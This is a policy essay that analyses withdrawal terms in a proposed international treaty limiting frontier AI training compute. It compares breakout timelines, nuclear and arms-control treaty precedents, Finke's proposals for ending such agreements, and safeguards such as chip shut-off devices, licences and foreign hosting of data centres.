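The removal rule also misses small clusters, because it applies only to covered clusters, which have more than 16 H100-equivalents. A state with 1,000 chips in 63 separate small sets would have nothing to remove, and after leaving it could connect them and reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days. The duty to certify that the state will be *unable* to train large models should cover this case, but applying the removal rule to a withdrawing state's total stock of chips would be safer.

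A state that has withdrawn can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that it is working towards ASI. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but it is narrower than they suggest. The Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, so the case is a poor guide to what the remaining parties may do on their own.

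### Notice without compliance

A state that gives notice of withdrawal and then refuses to remove anything is breaking the agreement, because it remains a party for 12 months after giving notice. The Executive Council can penalise it or recommend Protective Actions. But if the withdrawing state is the United States or China, it could use its seat on the Council to block both. The draft should suspend a state's vote on its own withdrawal from the day it gives notice.

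The law is less clear once the year is over. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles of the Vienna Convention that govern exits when a treaty has no rules of its own. Under Article 70 of the Convention, withdrawal frees a state from performing the treaty in future but doesn't affect obligations that arose from carrying it out before then. The other parties could argue that the withdrawing state must still remove its clusters, since that duty fell due before it left. The state could reply that Article XV imposes the duty "during this 12 month period", which has ended.

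Article 70 applies only where a treaty doesn't provide otherwise, so better drafting could settle the argument. One model is the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. For 20 years after a state withdraws, it must still honour the treaty for investments made before it left. The International Institute for Sustainable Development warns that governments that withdraw can therefore still face arbitration claims (IISD 2024). Investors who win these claims can ask courts abroad to seize the state's assets, but no court could seize a data centre from an unwilling government.

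Another model comes from the negotiations on the Paris climate agreement. AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean states, proposed that a withdrawal take effect only after the state had discharged all duties connected to its current commitment. The final text didn't include this. Under such a rule in an AI agreement, a state that kept its clusters would remain a member, bound by every duty. The superpowers could then hold a small state in the agreement forever by refusing to certify that it had met its duties, so someone other than the Executive Council should make that decision.

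Either clause would strengthen the legal case against a state that withdraws, but would not change its incentives. A government that complies with Article XV loses all its AI infrastructure, while one that refuses keeps its chips and faces sanctions or worse. The states most willing to comply never wanted a prohibited model, so they have the least reason to withdraw.

### Two timelines for 100,000 chips

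Suppose a party with 100,000 H100-equivalents in one linked cluster gives notice that it is withdrawing. In the lawful case, it lets the inspectors stay and removes its chips at an even rate, about 34 eight-chip servers a day for a year. In the hostile case, it expels the inspectors and starts training at once. Its cluster performs 10^20 operations a second, according to the formula for the length of a run.

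| Day | Lawful departure | Inspectors expelled on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 chips, all inspected | The run passes 10^24 FLOP within three hours |
| 5 | 99,000 chips left | 4 × 10^25 FLOP; a reply to another party's complaint falls due |
| 58 | 84,000 left | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as large as the biggest runs of 2025 |
| 183 | 50,000 left | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP; members that need six months can act |
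| 248 | 32,000 left | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 365 | None left; membership ends | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP; membership ends |

If members need six months to respond, a hostile leaver would finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP about four months before they could act. It could complete six such runs before its withdrawal took legal effect. Real runs would usually take longer, but the leaver could write its code and collect its data before giving notice.

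Members could probably respond faster to a state that withdraws than to one that never joined, because the withdrawal would alert them and they would already know where the cluster is. Sanctions would still be too slow. Only measures that stop the chips within weeks would help, which means sabotage, force or a device that members had installed beforehand.

Lawful withdrawal also carries a period of risk. A withdrawing state that changed its mind and expelled the inspectors after two months would still have more than 80,000 chips. Its breakout time wouldn't reach six months until day 248, when about 32,000 chips were left. Article XV sets no deadlines within the year, so a state could also keep all its chips until the last month, though members would then have had 11 months in which to prepare. Requiring the state to get below 32,000 chips within the first 60 days would shorten the period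 of risk considerably. Switching machines off and removing a vital part would be quicker than shipping them abroad.

For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, almost no schedule for removing chips is fast enough. Members that need six months could tolerate only 63 chips in a cluster, so the withdrawing party would remain a risk until nearly all its chips were gone.

### Earlier withdrawals

| State and treaty | Notice | What followed |
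|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, from December 1934 | Began building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, far above the old size limit |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Six months, from December 2001 | Started work on interceptor silos in Alaska within days of leaving |
| North Korea, NPT | Claimed that one day was enough, January 2003 | Tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 |
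| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months, from February 2019 | Tested a formerly banned type of missile 16 days after leaving |

In three of these cases, the state respected the notice period and used it to prepare. Japan was already designing *Yamato* when it gave notice. The MIRI draft's training limits would still bind a state during its notice year, but a government could plan a data centre or recruit engineers without breaking them.

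The United States withdrew lawfully from both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, but for different reasons. President Bush argued that the ABM Treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, which were outside the treaty. In 2019 the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. A party to an AI agreement could easily make either argument, citing a cluster in a state outside the agreement or suspicions that another member was violating it.

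North Korea is the closest parallel to the hostile timeline. It first gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. It sent the IAEA's inspectors home at the end of December 2002. Ten days later it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

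Other governments never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid. The United States still treats North Korea as a party in violation. Chairs of the treaty's conferences avoided a decision by keeping the country's nameplate themselves. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, almost four years after the inspectors had left. A country with 100,000 chips that left an AI agreement would need 58 days.

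States can also stop cooperating without withdrawing. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, although the treaty had no clause for suspension. Article XV doesn't cover suspension either. Negotiators could treat the expulsion of inspectors as notice of withdrawal, so that the removal duty would start at once.

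### The return of nuclear supplies

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the removal duty in their draft goes beyond what they readily found in the withdrawal clauses of past treaties. This is a fair remark about withdrawal clauses, but nuclear suppliers have developed a similar rule outside them.

In September 2009 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. It encourages suppliers of nuclear material and equipment to make buyers agree that the supplier may demand them back if the buyer ends, withdraws from or breaks its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The supplier could also demand any nuclear material, such as plutonium, produced with them. The Council also promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and affirmed that a state stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving. American law already required a right of return in most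 nuclear cooperation agreements.

The MIRI draft is harsher than Resolution 1887, which only encourages suppliers to include the condition, and a supplier may choose not to use its right. Article XV requires every withdrawing state to give up its clusters, whether or not anyone asks for them. It also covers chips the state made itself. This last difference matters most because North Korea got the plutonium for its first bombs from a reactor it had built itself, which no supplier could have reclaimed. A rule limited to supplied goods would likewise leave China with its Huawei chips.

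For importing states, the nuclear model has a legal advantage over Article XV because the condition is part of the sale and still applies after the buyer leaves the main treaty. Members of an AI agreement could put a return clause into every chip export, or lease the chips instead of selling them. A government could still refuse to return the chips, but the seller would have a separate claim that didn't depend on the interpretation of Article 70.

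### Ending an agreement by design

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how limits on AI should end, whereas most writing on the subject concerns the limits themselves. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computation used in training, while a few states outside the agreement have some ability to develop frontier AI. It also assumes that signatories can't switch off one another's chips, so their main reason to comply is that a violation would damage their reputation.

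Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them defines a level of success that would end the treaty. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal is reached. The survey has some errors, such as giving the NPT's notice period as six months, but they don't affect this finding.

Most supporters of an AI agreement want to lift its limit eventually, so the agreement needs conditions for relaxing it. Finke grades possible conditions on accuracy (whether they reflect the real level of danger) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell when they have been met).

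| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
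| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke considers accuracy the most important of the four, which favours progress in preparedness. But nobody has agreed on how much progress is enough, and a test can give false comfort. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Treaty parties who had relied on the first result would have relaxed their limit too early.

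Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Meanwhile, any party could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

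The fixed term gives parties a second way out of the agreement. A government that wanted to resume training could wait, reject the proposed conditions and refuse an extension. Every party would then be free of the agreement on the same day, with all its chips still in place, because Finke's recommendation doesn't require parties to give them up. Finke recognises that companies expecting this would prepare for it. The MIRI draft has no end date and instead provides for a review conference every three years.

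Finke bases the four months on how fast an outsider could build a data centre. Suppose a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If members had to wait longer than that before they could resume training, the outsider might catch up. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

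A short notice period lets a member leave quickly if states outside the agreement threaten it, but it also gives the remaining members less time to respond to the withdrawal. With four months' notice, a state that had 100,000 chips and allowed inspections until the last day would finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP about six months after giving notice. Members that needed six months to respond would have no margin. Under the MIRI draft, they would have almost 14 months to respond.

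Finke's scenario is a good reason to let members react quickly to a holdout, but withdrawal is a clumsy way to do it. Members could instead raise the limit together under the MIRI draft's fast procedure for changing thresholds and keep their inspectors. A 12-month notice period is therefore the better choice for an agreement with such a procedure.

If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty let states leave after about 14 years, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. When North Korea tried to leave the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN replied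 that it couldn't, and North Korea eventually resumed reporting. However, North Korea only had to submit reports under that treaty, while an AI agreement could require a state to give up its most valuable computers.

A state could also invoke Article 62, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might count as such a change. The parties could weaken this argument by stating in the agreement that they foresaw such an outsider.

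### Safeguards installed before anyone leaves

Promises are weakest when a state withdraws, so several proposals would let other states disable its chips without its cooperation. Scher and colleagues list three of these proposals as options but leave them out of Article XV, which they say is limited to minimal methods of deterrence.

The most direct safeguard is a mutual shut-off device. American and Chinese officials would install one in each other's clusters, and either side could permanently disable the other's chips. A device inside the chip would be hardest to remove, but *5 Plan A scenarios*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that such chips don't exist yet. Somebody would also have to deal with the chips already in use. Whoever holds a chip can tamper with it, and other states may not notice. A state that withdraws can also cut the network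 cable before a shut-off signal arrives.

Licences avoid the problem with the cable, because a chip that lost contact would stop by itself. Each chip would work only for a limited time unless several states renewed its permission. The larger the cluster, the shorter the licences would have to be. With 30-day licences, a party with 100,000 chips that expelled its inspectors just after a renewal could still perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about half as much computation as the largest runs of 2025. With weekly licences it could perform 6 × 10^25. To keep it below 10^24 FLOP, the licences would have to expire in under three hours, and then any fault in the licensing system could stop hospitals and banks within hours.

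Neither technology is close to large-scale use. Harack and colleagues judge that, with serious effort, states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years, using special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. That would cover monitoring, which is easier than disabling chips against the owner's wishes. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still lists hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre among the things an industry consortium should build.

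Hosting computing clusters in third countries needs no new chip technology. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China slow down together, and each makes its computing power easy for the other to destroy. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, says American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's machines without attacking its rival's territory. In *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, Buteau calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

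In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack or seizure, or be destroyed in a false alarm. A government that feared losing its machines might use them while it still could. These are strong objections, and the practical ones are nearly as serious. Mongolia's power stations have a total capacity of less than two gigawatts, and one gigawatt can run about 500,000 H100s with cooling, which is only 2 percent of America's stock.

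*AI 2040* would apply shut-off devices or foreign hosting only to computing power built after the deal. This suits a plan in which members keep building. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of it would be new after two years. The rule would be much less suitable for the MIRI draft. If members only replaced the tenth of their chips that failed each year, 19 percent of their stock would be new after two years and 41 percent after five.

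Caps on chip production are the easiest safeguard to put in place, because inspectors would need to watch only a few factories. A cap limits how many chips a withdrawing party can accumulate, though it doesn't disable the ones it already has. If a party's 100,000 chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 625,000 after two years, and a training run that takes 58 days today would take nine. The *AI 2040* scenario would limit the pace of growth and have governments auction permits for new capacity. One person who worked on it prefers much tighter limits on supply and thinks these could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

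| Safeguard | Chips it covers | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off devices | Mostly new ones | Years away in a form that resists tampering | The holder can cut the signal or alter the chip |
| Licences from several states | New ones | Years away | A dispute or fault can stop essential services |
| Hosting in third countries | Those that owners agree to place abroad | Possible now, but slow to build | Hosts may refuse or seize the machines |
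| Caps on chip output | Future production | Possible once inspectors are in the factories | Existing chips keep working |

The location of the chips also matters. The MIRI draft moves them into declared facilities. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, an annotated earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that this would make them easier for other parties to destroy. But it could also help a withdrawing party, because 100,000 chips in one building can work on a single training run. If the same chips were split evenly among ten sites with only slow links between them, each group of 10,000 would need 19 months for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of about 30,000 H100-equivalents per site would give members roughly six months before a withdrawing party could finish such a run, and it would need no special hardware. Existing large sites would have to be split up, and better methods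 of training across distant sites would weaken the protection.

### Whether hard exit terms keep states out

Governments are more willing to sign an agreement they can leave. Finke warns that a state that finds the terms too restrictive may break them instead. Critics of the MIRI draft argue that no superpower would create a body and give it power that the superpower could never take back.

MIRI replies that states would be worse off outside the agreement. By the time governments negotiated it, at least some leaders would be very worried about ASI. A state that joined could use chips to run existing models, while one that refused or left would be denied chips or risk having its projects disrupted, so withdrawal would look unattractive whatever Article XV required. The drafters add that they have no special expertise in exit terms, have little confidence in these ones and expect governments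 to negotiate over them at length.

The reply is fairly persuasive for states that import their chips. After five years, the host country with 100,000 foreign-owned chips would earn $155 million a year from them outside the agreement and $263 million inside it, where failed chips are replaced. If it joins and later leaves, it earns nothing from them. It should still join unless it thinks the chance that it will have left by then is above 41 percent. With the full expansion to 400,000 chips, that threshold rises to 85 percent. Few governments would join an agreement if they thought they were anywhere near that likely to leave it.

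The reply is much weaker for the United States and China, which can make chips without the coalition and whose membership the agreement needs most. Under Article XV, a future American president who wanted to leave would have to remove or destroy about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, overseen by a Council whose only other original member is China. The reply also assumes that leaders stay worried, but a state is most likely to withdraw after an election or a crisis has brought in leaders who are unconvinced by the warnings behind the agreement.

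A milder rule might deter fewer states from joining and lose little security. A state that withdrew could keep its chips as long as inspectors stayed with them and the old training limit still applied. It would have to surrender them only if it expelled the inspectors. The IAEA already does something similar under its older agreements, which cover particular reactors and materials and can continue whether or not the state belongs to the NPT. A government that left over a trade dispute or a quarrel about voting rights could accept this. A government that refused would reveal its intentions on the first day, while the registry was still accurate.
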